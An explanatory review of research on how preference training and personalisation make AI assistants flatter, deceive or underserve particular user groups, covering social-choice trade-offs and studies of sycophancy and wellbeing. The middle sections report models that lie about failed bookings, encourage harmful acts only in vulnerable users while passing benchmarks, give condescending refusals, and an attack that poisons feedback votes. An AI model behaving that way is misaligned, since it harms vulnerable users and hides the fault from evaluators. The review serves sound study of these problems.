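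Brodkey and colleagues ran a second test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, playing sixteen kinds of reader, rated six answers to a question about why the sky is blue. The gap was 7% for the new method and 36% for ordinary Nash learning. Random answers did much worse than before, at 74%, partly because two of the six were factually wrong. Both tests involve only choosing among a few fixed options, which is much simpler than training an assistant to write. The guarantee's precision grows only with the square root of the number of users sampled from a group, so matching the population-wide guarantee for a group that makes up 1% of users takes a population sample about a hundred times as large. The guarantee also covers only the groups that someone has listed.

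### Average benefit or the worst-off group

When users' interests conflict, a company can't use better methods alone to decide whom its assistant should serve. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats several goals, including raising total welfare and limiting harm, as different ways of choosing from the same set of possible effects on people. Mathematics can describe that set, but the company still needs a reason to choose one option from it.

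The case for maximising average benefit depends on three premises: a given amount of benefit matters equally whoever receives it, a large enough gain for some people can outweigh a loss for others, and we can compare gains and losses between people. The economist John Harsanyi defended averaging by asking what a person would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone in the population. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the hundred users who show an assistant their business plans would choose balanced replies.

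Critics usually attack the second premise. Suppose flattery were worth 1.6 to the majority instead of 1.0. Its average value would rise to 0.94, and under the rule the assistant should flatter everyone, even though one user in ten might lose their savings. A defender can reply that if the numbers are right, then by definition the pleasure of nine people outweighs the ruin of one, and that we are uncomfortable because we don't believe the numbers. That reply is fair as applied to the example, but it makes the rule depend heavily on the third premise, and nobody has a reliable way to compare the enjoyment of praise with the loss of savings.

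People who favor protecting the worst-off group reject this trade. Their main premise is that a company shouldn't give more to people who already do better if that means giving less to the people who benefit least. Chakraborty and colleagues take this egalitarian rule from the economist Amartya Sen's work on social choice. The rule also requires comparing people to identify the worst-off group, but it doesn't require adding up their gains and losses.

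Applied strictly, the rule has absurd consequences. Suppose option X is worth 1.0 to 90% of users and 0.30 to the other 10%, while option Y is worth 0.32 and 0.31. The rule picks Y because its lowest value is higher. Compared with X, 90% of users lose 0.68 each, 10% gain 0.01 each, and the average falls from 0.93 to about 0.32. The 0.01 difference that decides the choice is also smaller than the error in almost any measure of benefit, so a slightly different sample could reverse it.

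Someone can reject Y and still give priority to people who are badly off. They could count gains to the smaller group a hundred times over and still prefer X, since Y comes out ahead only if those gains count more than 612 times over. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-group objective may be too conservative, and offer a version that combines it with the average. If a company scored each option by a weighted sum of its average and its lowest group value, a 2% weight on the average would be enough to select X. A company could instead set a minimum for every group and choose the option with the highest average among those that meet it. With a minimum of 0.25, both X and Y would qualify, and the company would choose X for its higher average.

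In the original business-plan example, both rules choose the balanced reply. It has the highest average, and its lowest score in any group is 0.9, compared with 0.5 for the blunt reply and −5 for the flattering one. Flattery wins under the Borda count and Nash learning because those methods work from votes. A company can therefore object to flattery in that case without settling the ethical dispute, but it still needs to know how much each reply is worth to people.

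### Letting each user choose

Another answer is to give different users different replies. In the example, the company could flatter the 90% and give the 10% a balanced answer. Everyone would then get the reply they prefer, and the average would rise from 0.91 to 1.0. This assumes that users are good judges of their own benefit, that a reply mainly affects the person who receives it, and that the company can find out what each person wants.

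The last assumption is a practical problem. A user-specific reward model would take both the reply and the user as inputs, so the same reply could score well for one person and badly for another. But each person provides very little data. If users react with a heart to one message in a thousand, as they did on Meta's assistant, someone who receives a thousand replies supplies about one heart. A company can compensate by learning from similar users, as MaxMin-RLHF does when it sorts people into groups, or by asking users what they want.

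Flattering a cautious user loses 6 points, whereas giving a balanced reply to someone who wanted flattery loses only 0.1. If the company isn't sure which kind of user it has, it should flatter only when the chance of a cautious one is below about 1.6%. If it flatters everyone in the majority but also mistakenly flatters more than 15% of the cautious users, the average falls below 0.91, and the company would have done better to give everyone a balanced reply.

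Choosing one weighting of goals before knowing what a user wants can also limit the replies available later. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) compares a model trained on one fixed weighting with an ideal system that keeps a wider choice of replies and picks one after learning what the user wants. The trained model concentrates on replies that suit its weighting, so it may no longer produce the ones another user needs. Adding a settings menu to a model that has learned only to flatter may not restore its ability to criticise well.

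The assumption about self-knowledge fails where the stakes are highest. Someone in a manic episode asks the assistant to support a plan to empty a savings account, and rates its encouragement highly. With a pooled reward model, the choices of other people offer some protection, because most raters would probably prefer a reply to that request that urged caution. A model trained on this user's ratings alone would have no such protection. It would learn to encourage the plan, and it would learn this faster the better it was at personalisation. (Whether ordinary training can also teach a model to exploit signs of who it is talking to is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

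This user may want different things at different times. When well, they might tell the assistant to question any large purchase made late at night. A company that followed this instruction would respect the user's considered preference, whereas one that learned from each night's ratings would override it. The first company would still have to decide what to do if the user asked to cancel the instruction at three in the morning. Agreeing at once would leave the user with little protection, but refusing might overrule someone who had simply changed their mind. Delaying the cancellation by a day or two would help in many cases, although it would frustrate people who had good reasons to act quickly.

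Replies can also affect people other than the user. A user who wants to hear that her sister is to blame for their quarrel may get that reply, and the sister's preferences don't count. A personal reward model also doesn't help new users, who have expressed no preferences. The company still has to choose a default for them and limits for everyone, which means deciding again how to weigh some people's benefit against others'.

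## Models that learn to treat users differently

In the business-plan example, training pushed the assistant to flatter everyone, which did more harm to the cautious users. A model can also learn to act differently toward each group, for instance by criticising most people's plans and encouraging only users who show signs of wanting encouragement. This is harder to spot by reading a sample of replies than flattery of everyone, because if the assistant flatters only one user in fifty, nearly all the replies will look sound.

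### Why training can favour it

Suppose 98% of users approve of sound advice and dislike harmful validation, while the other 2% do the reverse.

| How the assistant behaves | Approval among the 98% | Approval among the 2% | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 100% | 0% | 98% |
| Validation for everyone | 0% | 100% | 2% |
| Validation for the 2% only | 100% | 100% | 100% |

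Once the model gives everyone sound advice, it can raise approval further only by finding the 2% of users who disapprove of that advice and validating them instead. All the harm therefore comes from an update that raises overall approval by two points. A breakdown by group would make the update look even better, because approval in the harmed group rises from zero to 100%.

The 2% have little effect on an average over all users, but they can still affect how the model learns to treat them, because each training conversation adjusts the model mainly for similar conversations. Having few such users slows this learning but doesn't reverse it. If the two groups write differently enough for the network to distinguish them, approval from the 98% does little to correct what the model learns from the 2%.

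The model needs a cue that is much more common among the vulnerable 2% than among other users. Suppose half of the vulnerable users use a certain phrase, and so do 1% of everyone else. Among 10,000 users, that is 100 vulnerable users and 98 others. Validating everyone who uses the phrase gains 100 thumbs-up and loses 98, a net gain of two. In general, if every other user objects to validation, the cue has to be more than 49 times as common among the 2% to produce a net gain. If only a quarter of the others would mark it down, a cue about 12 times as common is enough. Long conversations and stored memories make such cues easier to find.

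### An experiment with simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in practice. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained for safety, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. They trained it with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single replies marked good or bad and so suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In each round, the latest model talked to the simulated users, and the researchers trained it on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations. They repeated this until ratings levelled off.

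There were four settings, with about 128,000 different opening situations between them:

- In therapy-talk, users said they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rated the assistant well if it supported them.
- In booking-assistance, the assistant tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to mark the assistant down for mentioning it.
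- In action-advice, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards.
- In political-questions, users revealed their opinions in the way they asked.

At first every user gave ratings the model could exploit, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model urged people towards violence, theft and drug use. It claimed failed bookings had gone through, or carried on as if it had never tried to book. It left out the drawbacks of smoking and agreed with extreme political views. KTO explores only by random sampling, so the model had first produced slightly worse replies by chance, and training built on those that earned better ratings.

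Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic. Most users preferred honest advice, and only a small share were "gameable", meaning harmful replies could win their approval. Background notes implied that gameable users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them in harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect hardly weakened when the gameable share was smaller.

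The researchers also wrote two openings that differed only in the user's character, and the same trained model answered them in opposite ways. They report that the exact wording of the difference didn't matter, and that targeting appeared even when the notes no longer described gameable users as gullible. Apparently, any consistent difference between the groups could serve as the cue.

Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after this kind of training. The paper presents those runs as a check on the harmful behaviour in general. Its detailed work on targeting used the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

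### Why tests and filters missed it

Scores on two standard benchmarks for sycophancy and one for toxicity often didn't change, even after training in which every user was gameable. When only 2% of users in therapy-talk were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original. The benchmarks contain nothing that resembles a gameable user, so they never trigger the behaviour. Security researchers use the term "backdoor" for a hidden behaviour that depends on a cue. Attackers usually plant backdoors, but here ordinary training on ratings produced one.

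Even when safety examples made up three-quarters of the training data, the model stayed about as harmful in therapy conversations as it was without them. Its benchmark scores improved, though, so a company relying on those scores would have thought the problem was shrinking.

Filtering worked better in some settings. Before training, GPT-4o-mini checked each conversation and removed those it judged harmful. Williams and colleagues tried four versions, including one that rated harm on a five-point scale and one that used the removed replies as bad examples, and none was best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the assistant from lying about failed bookings, but the assistant then began talking users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. In therapy-talk, the filter caught most of the openly harmful conversations,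 but the model still learned to produce more of them from the borderline cases that got through.

The researchers also let one trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, even when the facts gave little support for that. Written reasoning may not reflect what drives a model's reply, so this is weak evidence of intent. It more strongly suggests that asking a model why it encouraged someone won't reliably reveal that ratings had rewarded the encouragement.

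### How far the result carries

No real users rated replies in these experiments. Williams and colleagues concede that their action-advice setting is unrealistic, and say that a trial with real users would be expensive and possibly unethical. Their argument depends on only a small minority of real users rewarding harmful replies, which is easy to believe. It also depends on the model being able to identify those users from what they write, but real people in trouble may not write in any consistent way.

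The model also learned mainly from the simulated ratings. Companies combine several rewards, as Meta did when it gave helpfulness more than twice the weight of hearts, and a strong reward for sound advice could outweigh the ratings a few users give for validation. The safety examples partly tested that defence and failed, but they taught good behaviour in general and didn't score the model's replies to gameable users. Larger models would probably be better at reading users, but they also start with better safety training, so the 8-billion-parameter result doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

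A model's ability to tailor replies to its raters also depends on whose ratings it is trained on. Users rate replies to their own messages, so the model can draw on what those messages reveal about them. Paid annotators usually judge other people's conversations, which contain no information about the annotator. Training on annotators' choices therefore mostly rules out this kind of targeting, even if annotators are just as easy to fool as users.

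### Follow-up evidence

Later studies have tested parts of the argument. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) challenges the assumption that pooling many people's votes dilutes any one person's influence. It describes an attack in which a user prompts the model to choose between a normal reply and a planted one, such as fake news, and upvotes the planted reply whenever it appears. Training on those votes can then change what the model tells everyone. The attack is deliberate and its effects aren't targeted at particular users, but it supports the premise that a few raters can influence a model's behavior.

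*When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) suggests that the vulnerable 2% may not be a fixed group. People's susceptibility varied with how the model framed its message, and appeals to authority or emotion had the strongest effects, some of which lasted a week. If vulnerability comes and goes, 2% of conversations could involve far more than 2% of users over a year, and a company couldn't protect them by drawing up a list of vulnerable people.

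The closest evidence from commercial models comes from Meta. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages from invented users and recorded whether each user's claim deserved agreement and how open the user seemed to disagreement. An automated grader, which matched human judgements about 92% of the time, counted replies that didn't challenge a claim when they should have. Across 14 models, this happened in 34% of replies to users who seemed closed to disagreement, 17% for those in the middle and 14% for those who seemed open.

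These models give worse answers to people who seem to want agreement. The study can't show that user ratings caused this, since a model could learn the same behavior from polite human writing. But ratings could reinforce it, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in three public datasets of human choices between replies that the preference for validation was also stronger when the user seemed closed to disagreement.

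One of those datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, was part of the safety data that Williams and colleagues had mixed in. The preferred reply was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of its pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%. This preference for agreeable replies might be one reason the safety data had so little effect. But much of the agreement was with users who were right, and the gap was only about three percentage points for mistaken moral claims.

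Replacing user ratings with an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove the pressure to flatter either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write marking schemes for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, and some of the schemes rewarded validation. They picked 20 schemes that seemed likely to encourage flattery, then trained a small Llama model on each one and on each of 20 opposites. The model wrongly agreed 39.9% of the time on average when trained on the schemes, and 36.9% when trained on their opposites. The schemes made the model slightly more agreeable in general, whereas Williams and colleagues had produced a model that singled out particular people.

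### Worse answers for less educated users

Models also treat groups differently even when nobody seems to have rewarded them for it. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography of the person asking. In one experiment, paired biographies listed the same hobbies and used similar wording but gave different levels of education. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 science questions that each model answered correctly.

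| Model | No biography | American, more educated | Iranian, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |

Claude lost 26 points for the less educated Iranian but less than one for the more educated one, so neither nationality nor schooling alone explains the drop. GPT-4's score barely changed in this experiment, though in another it fell two or three points for less educated users from three countries. Llama did almost as badly for the educated American as for the less educated Iranian. In the three-country experiment, however, it scored about 90% for educated users, slightly more than with no biography, and about 75% for less educated users. The researchers adapted the educated users' biographies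 in that experiment from real ones and generated the others, so writing style may explain part of that gap.

Some of Claude's losses were refusals. It declined 10.9% of questions from less educated foreigners, compared with 3.6% when it was given no biography. When one such user asked on which day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, Claude said the subject was unrelated to his interests and suggested discussing something else, though it answered the same question correctly for other users. The researchers judged 44% of its refusals to less educated users condescending or mocking, and some of these imitated broken English.

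Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies were caricatures. People also rarely introduce themselves before asking a science question, but an assistant with a memory feature may already hold similar details about them. The cause of the different treatment is unclear. The researchers suggest that raters who knew little about a topic may have rewarded answers that confirmed their mistakes, or that training taught Claude to avoid misleading people who seemed unlikely to understand. Prejudice in the training text is another possible cause.

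### Whether newer models still do it

All three models are now old. The peer-reviewed version, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), repeats the conclusions but doesn't establish that current models behave the same way. Most evidence on newer models comes from tests that change the language of the question without describing the user.

Some of the evidence on language is encouraging. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended medical questions to models in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 2% of them in Zulu and none in English, whereas GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall and Gemini-3-Flash none. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested four models on 433 engineering questions in Persian and English. Their scores in English ranged from 0.2 points lower than in Persian (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 2.5 points higher (Grok 4), and none of the gaps was significant. But *NaijaFacts*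 (2026) found that leading models answered questions about Nigeria less accurately in Nigerian languages than in English, and least accurately in Yorùbá. A model trained on little Yorùbá text may be less able to answer in it, which is a different fault from withholding an answer it could give.

Fluency in English still affects the quality of replies, at least from open-weight models. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real writing requests in Chinese, had a model translate them into English of varying quality, and gave a sample to 34 models. Spelling and grammar mistakes mostly didn't carry over into the replies, but weak organisation and vocabulary did. An automated judge rated replies 0.04 to 0.14 points higher out of five for each step up a four-level scale on one aspect of fluency, so the gap between the worst and best English on one aspect is at most about 0.4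 points. Bias could explain only part of that gap, because a badly organised request is harder for anyone to answer well.

The way a person writes can also change answers that should be the same for everyone. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) inserted real conversations from 1,396 people before questions about symptoms, legal rights, benefits, politics and salaries. Llama 3 70B answered nearly half of the medical questions differently for Black and White users. It was more likely to tell Black users to see a doctor, although a physician had confirmed that the advice shouldn't depend on who was asking. On the salary questions, the models recommended lower pay for non-White applicants.

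The "nearly half" figure sounds worse than it is, because with thousands of conversations even a tiny difference is statistically significant. For the medical and legal topics, the researchers had also picked the questions on which each model was least certain. In their charts, the average shifts by gender and ethnicity are a few percentage points in the chance of a yes, or some hundreds of dollars in salary. The groups had also talked about different things in the earlier conversations, so the models may have reacted to the topic as well as the style.

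### Memory and user profiles

Many assistants now keep notes about a user and insert them before each new message, which gives the model far more information about the user than their phrasing does. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the invented user before each test message. Wrongful agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect, so the models were responding to the fit between the person and the question. When a long conversation separated the profile from the message, the rise over the baseline was only 2 to 4 points.

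Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used two weeks of chatbot conversations from each of 38 American students. They summarized each student's history in a profile, then asked language models for advice on ten personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user was at fault.

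Profiles raised the rate by an estimated 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 30% without any context), 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 (from 36%) and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini (from 73%). Full conversation histories added only 12, 2 and 4 points, respectively. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which Jain and colleagues suspect mattered more than the facts about the user. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either profiles or histories.

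The newest models in the two studies look better, though not uniformly, and the tests differ too much to establish a trend. Jain and colleagues also found no significant difference by gender or political views. Memory seems to have made models more agreeable across groups in their sample, though 38 students are too few to rule out a modest gap.

Other work has found effects that favour some groups. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) used standard tests of emotional understanding, with questions about imaginary third parties and answers agreed by experts. Models did better when their memory described a privileged user than a disadvantaged one, although the questions had nothing to do with the user. In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that facts about the user, such as age, occupation or disability, changed the considerations four models cited on open-ended questions. The final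 answers could still look plausible, so a reviewer who read only those could miss the change.

### When different treatment is adaptation

People often want an assistant to treat them differently. A nurse who asks about a dose expects a technical answer, while a worried parent needs a plainer one that says when to call a doctor. Someone who has given up drinking will be glad if a recipe leaves out the wine. A useful test of a difference in treatment is whether the user would accept the reason for it if told.

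The nurse and the parent would accept the reasons for how the assistant treated them. The man who asked about ovulation would be unlikely to accept that he got no answer because he comes from a village and likes fishing. Most people in distress would not accept that the assistant supported their plan because similar users give high ratings when it supports them. The test also applies to smaller irritations. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) lists ways assistants overuse what they know about users, such as raising private matters in the wrong setting or working a known taste into an unrelated answer.

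The reason given for treating users differently has to be the real one. The model trained by Williams and colleagues could always produce a kind explanation for bad advice, and a user might well have accepted it. A company can get closer to the real cause by changing one detail of a user's profile and checking whether the reply changes, a method a later section describes.

A user's state of mind also affects which explanations they accept. Someone in a manic episode may reject the explanation that the assistant questioned their plan because they seemed unwell, but accept it a month later. Judging by what they would accept when well fits the standard of benefit used so far, but it also lets a company defend almost any interference by claiming that the user would later agree. That claim is stronger if the user asked for such caution in advance.

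A user's acceptance isn't always enough to justify a reply, because the reply can still be unfair to someone else. For example, she may accept one that unfairly blames her sister for their quarrel. Some differences in treatment are also justified even if the user objects. If someone has just said he wants to poison a neighbour, an assistant should refuse him information about toxins that it would give a gardener, because refusing protects the neighbour.

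## What is known about real groups of users

So far, most evidence that a model can please a group while serving it badly comes from simulated users and invented profiles. To show that a company's metrics hide harm to real people, researchers would have to find a group that ends up worse off but still approves of the assistant or uses it as much as before, and show that the overall metric rises or stays level as a result.

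Any of these can be true without the others. The retired man who talks to an assistant every evening raises engagement, but the habit may not harm him. People harmed by an update may say so in their ratings, and then breaking the ratings down by group would reveal the problem.

### Emotional use in a small group

In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of ChatGPT and its users' emotional lives. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed more than three million conversations without anyone reading them. A language model answered set questions about each conversation, such as whether the user was seeking support or whether the assistant had used a pet name, and the researchers kept only the answers.

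The study focused on heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for spoken conversation. Heavy users were people who had ranked at least once among the 1,000 people sending the most voice messages in a day. Even in this group, most people showed a typical emotional cue in fewer than 1% of their conversations, if at all. The cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth of these users, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

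The team also sent a short pop-up survey to heavy users and a random sample of voice users, and received 4,076 replies. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to say that a change in its voice or personality would upset them. Those who called it a friend also showed more emotional cues in their conversations. But few people in either group saw it as a friend, and the replies came only from people who chose to answer.

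These figures show that a small group uses ChatGPT very differently from everyone else, but not that anyone was worse off, since an emotional cue is not a harm. Phang and colleagues warn that effects on such a group "may not be noticeable when averaging or sampling across the whole platform".

Comparing heavy users with others can easily mislead. In ordinary use, most of the cues appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text, apparently because people who wanted an emotional conversation chose voice. When the second study randomly assigned people to voice or text, voice users showed no clear increase in the cues.

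### A month with ChatGPT

In the second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 American adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a warmer, more engaging voice, and separately to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that interferes with the rest of life.

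The table shows how much people in each mode used ChatGPT, and how their final scores differed from those of text users after adjusting for starting scores, age, gender and time spent. Lower scores are better.

| Mode | Minutes per day | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 | baseline | baseline | baseline |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
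| Engaging voice | 6.16 | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |

People who used the engaging voice talked with the assistant for about 42% longer than people who used text, but ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent. On average, a change that raised engagement didn't make people worse off. However, the mode affected how long people talked, so adjusting for time spent partly undoes the random assignment. The advantages of voice also faded among people who used it for longer.

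Across all modes, people who spent more time with ChatGPT finished the month lonelier, more dependent and with less social contact. These links were fairly weak. The correlation between time spent and change in social contact was −0.22, so time spent accounted for about 5% of the variation.

The researchers assigned the mode and the topics, but participants decided how long to talk beyond the five minutes. Their daily averages ranged from one minute to almost 28. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may talk to ChatGPT more and see friends less, so heavier use and less socializing would be linked even if the chatbot had no effect. Fang and colleagues could adjust for how lonely people were at the start, but not for events they didn't know about. To test whether longer use itself had an effect, they would have had to randomly assign daily limits or minimums. Limits would be easier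 to justify, because a high minimum might expose some participants to the harm under study.

Phang and colleagues illustrate how hard such correlations are to interpret. People who began with little social contact tended to use ChatGPT more, and people who used it more tended to lose social contact. Yet those who began with little contact tended to gain some, despite their heavier use. This could be regression to the mean, in which people with an unusually low score tend to score closer to average the next time, whatever happens in between.

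The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could explain why loneliness and social contact both fell slightly on average. About three-fifths of the 2,539 people who joined the trial didn't complete it. If people whom ChatGPT upset were more likely to drop out, the results understate the harm.

Some results differed between groups. Among people who scored high on dependence early on, those with the engaging voice ended up less dependent than those with text. Discussing personal topics was linked to even less social contact among people who already had little. If both effects are real, a design can help some lonely or dependent users and harm others. However, the researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, when the assigned mode could already have affected it. They also tested many such combinations, so a few would look significant by chance.

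*Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2025), the two teams' joint summary, says that the links with heavy use do not prove causation and advises against generalising from them.

### How common risky conversations are

In January 2026 Anthropic published *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of how assistants affect people's judgement. The study used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The models rated each of three risks as absent, mild, moderate or severe: that a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement with Claude's, or lead the user to act against their own values. Confirming a user's delusion about a government plot, for example, counted as a severe risk of false belief.

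Severe risk of false belief was the most common of the three at that level, occurring in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About one conversation in 300 involved a user in a severely vulnerable state, such as an acute crisis. At these rates, an assistant that held 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of false belief.

The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software. Software conversations made up about 40% of the total, so an update that made relationship advice much worse but coding help slightly better could look like an improvement overall.

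Most of these ratings describe a conversation's possible effect on the user. In 0.048% of conversations, or about one in 2,100, there were signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief. Some users had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of such beliefs. In another 0.018%, users had acted in ways that seemed to conflict with their own values, for instance by sending a message drafted by Claude that they later regretted. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

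But classification errors could also inflate the figures. The team reports that over 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's, a loose standard on a four-level scale. Even rare mistakes matter when the true rate is this low. If the classifier wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about two-thirds of the conversations it flagged as severe would actually be harmless.

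The study also examined each conversation separately, so it can't show how many people had such conversations over a year, or what they would have believed without Claude. It gives good evidence that Claude sometimes encourages people in false beliefs, and weaker evidence about how many of them are worse off as a result.

### Whether those users approve

Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher approval rating than average. The pattern held across subjects, so a tendency for people seeking advice to rate more generously than programmers can't explain it.

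Approval was also above average when users had adopted a false belief. It was well below average when they had acted against their values or accepted a moral judgement that wasn't their own, and users in those conversations often showed signs of regret. Harm can therefore lower ratings when users notice it, but may raise them when they don't.

These last results follow partly from how the classifier recognised each case. It treated remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" as a sign that a user had adopted a false belief, and remarks such as "I regretted it instantly" as a sign of a regretted action. Users who write the first kind of remark are likely to press thumbs-up, and those who write the second will probably press thumbs-down.

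The figures also don't show how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. A lonely and frightened user may press thumbs-up simply because the assistant listened, and might have done the same if it had also questioned their beliefs. In that case, training on ratings wouldn't push the assistant to encourage those beliefs, even if users rated such conversations highly. The incentive depends on the difference between the same person's ratings of the two replies, and these data include a rating for only one.

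Ratings also affect a model only to the extent that its training rewards reflect them. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They generated 3,600 conversations designed to invite replies that undermine the user's judgement, and kept the 360 that most reliably drew such replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each. The team repeatedly sampled a few of these replies and kept the one that the preference model scored highest. If the preference model had favoured harmful replies, it would have picked them more often as the samples grew larger.

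They remained about as common as before. The preference model didn't favor such replies, as users apparently did, but using it wouldn't have stopped an assistant from writing them either. The test used artificial conversations, and the grader that labelled the replies was unreliable. It sometimes labelled the same advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best".

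### Harmful compared with what

Experiments can compare two replies by giving them to similar people. In a 2026 *Science* study, Cheng and colleagues asked people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic AI or one that didn't flatter them. Those who had talked to the sycophantic AI were more convinced that they had been in the right and less inclined to apologise. The team also found that chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

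Ben Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that these experiments don't establish that using chatbots causes harm, because that depends on what people would have done otherwise. The 49% figure compares chatbots with advice columnists and strangers on Reddit, but most people take a quarrel to a spouse or a friend, who may flatter them as much as a chatbot would, or more. In one experiment, the other AI was also instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so part of the difference in that experiment could come from the effect of condemnation.

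How much this objection matters depends on the question. Someone who asks whether chatbots are good for society needs to know what they replace, and as Tappin says, researchers know little about that. A company deciding whether to release an update can instead leave users with the current version, so comparing two AIs, as Cheng and colleagues did, makes sense for that decision. But no company's current version condemns its users, so the comparison needs a more ordinary alternative to flattery.

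### Three weeks of flattery

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people, representative of the US population, to four groups. Three groups discussed a personal matter with an AI every other day for three weeks, and a control group had no AI. The neutral AI presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. The sycophantic AI had the same instructions about tone and style but supported the user's views. The third AI challenged users.

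After their conversations, people with the sycophantic AI felt better and more understood than those with the neutral AI, and they found the conversations more helpful. But they reported less satisfaction with their social lives over the three weeks, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

This is the best evidence that one change to an assistant can raise people's approval of it while making something else in their lives worse. Because the team assigned people at random, the needs or personalities of those given the sycophantic assistant can't easily explain both results.

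But the drop in satisfaction was small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person with the neutral AI would be more satisfied about 56% of the time. The average drop of 0.19 points could mean either that everyone lost a little or that one person in ten lost almost two points.

Lower satisfaction isn't necessarily a harm. A person who finally feels understood by an AI might realise that their friends never listen. Ibrahim and colleagues offer the less hopeful explanation that effortless agreement makes ordinary conversation seem worse by comparison. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other humans than by the AI, by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. Feeling understood by the AI had no measurable effect on whether people felt understood by others, or on their willingness to admit that they might be wrong.

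In another experiment, with 1,099 people, users who had a single conversation with the sycophantic AI didn't blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than users who talked to the neutral AI. This doesn't fit well with the result in *Science*, although Myra Cheng and Cinoo Lee worked on both studies. The two studies measured slightly different things. But Tappin's argument implies that if part of the earlier effect came from comparing flattery with condemnation, using a neutral AI as the comparison should shrink it.

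In a third experiment, participants who had one conversation with the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to feel understood by someone close to them. This effect was larger for friends and relatives than for romantic partners. A person who relies on friends for advice might therefore lose more than someone with a partner, although the experiment measured only expectations.

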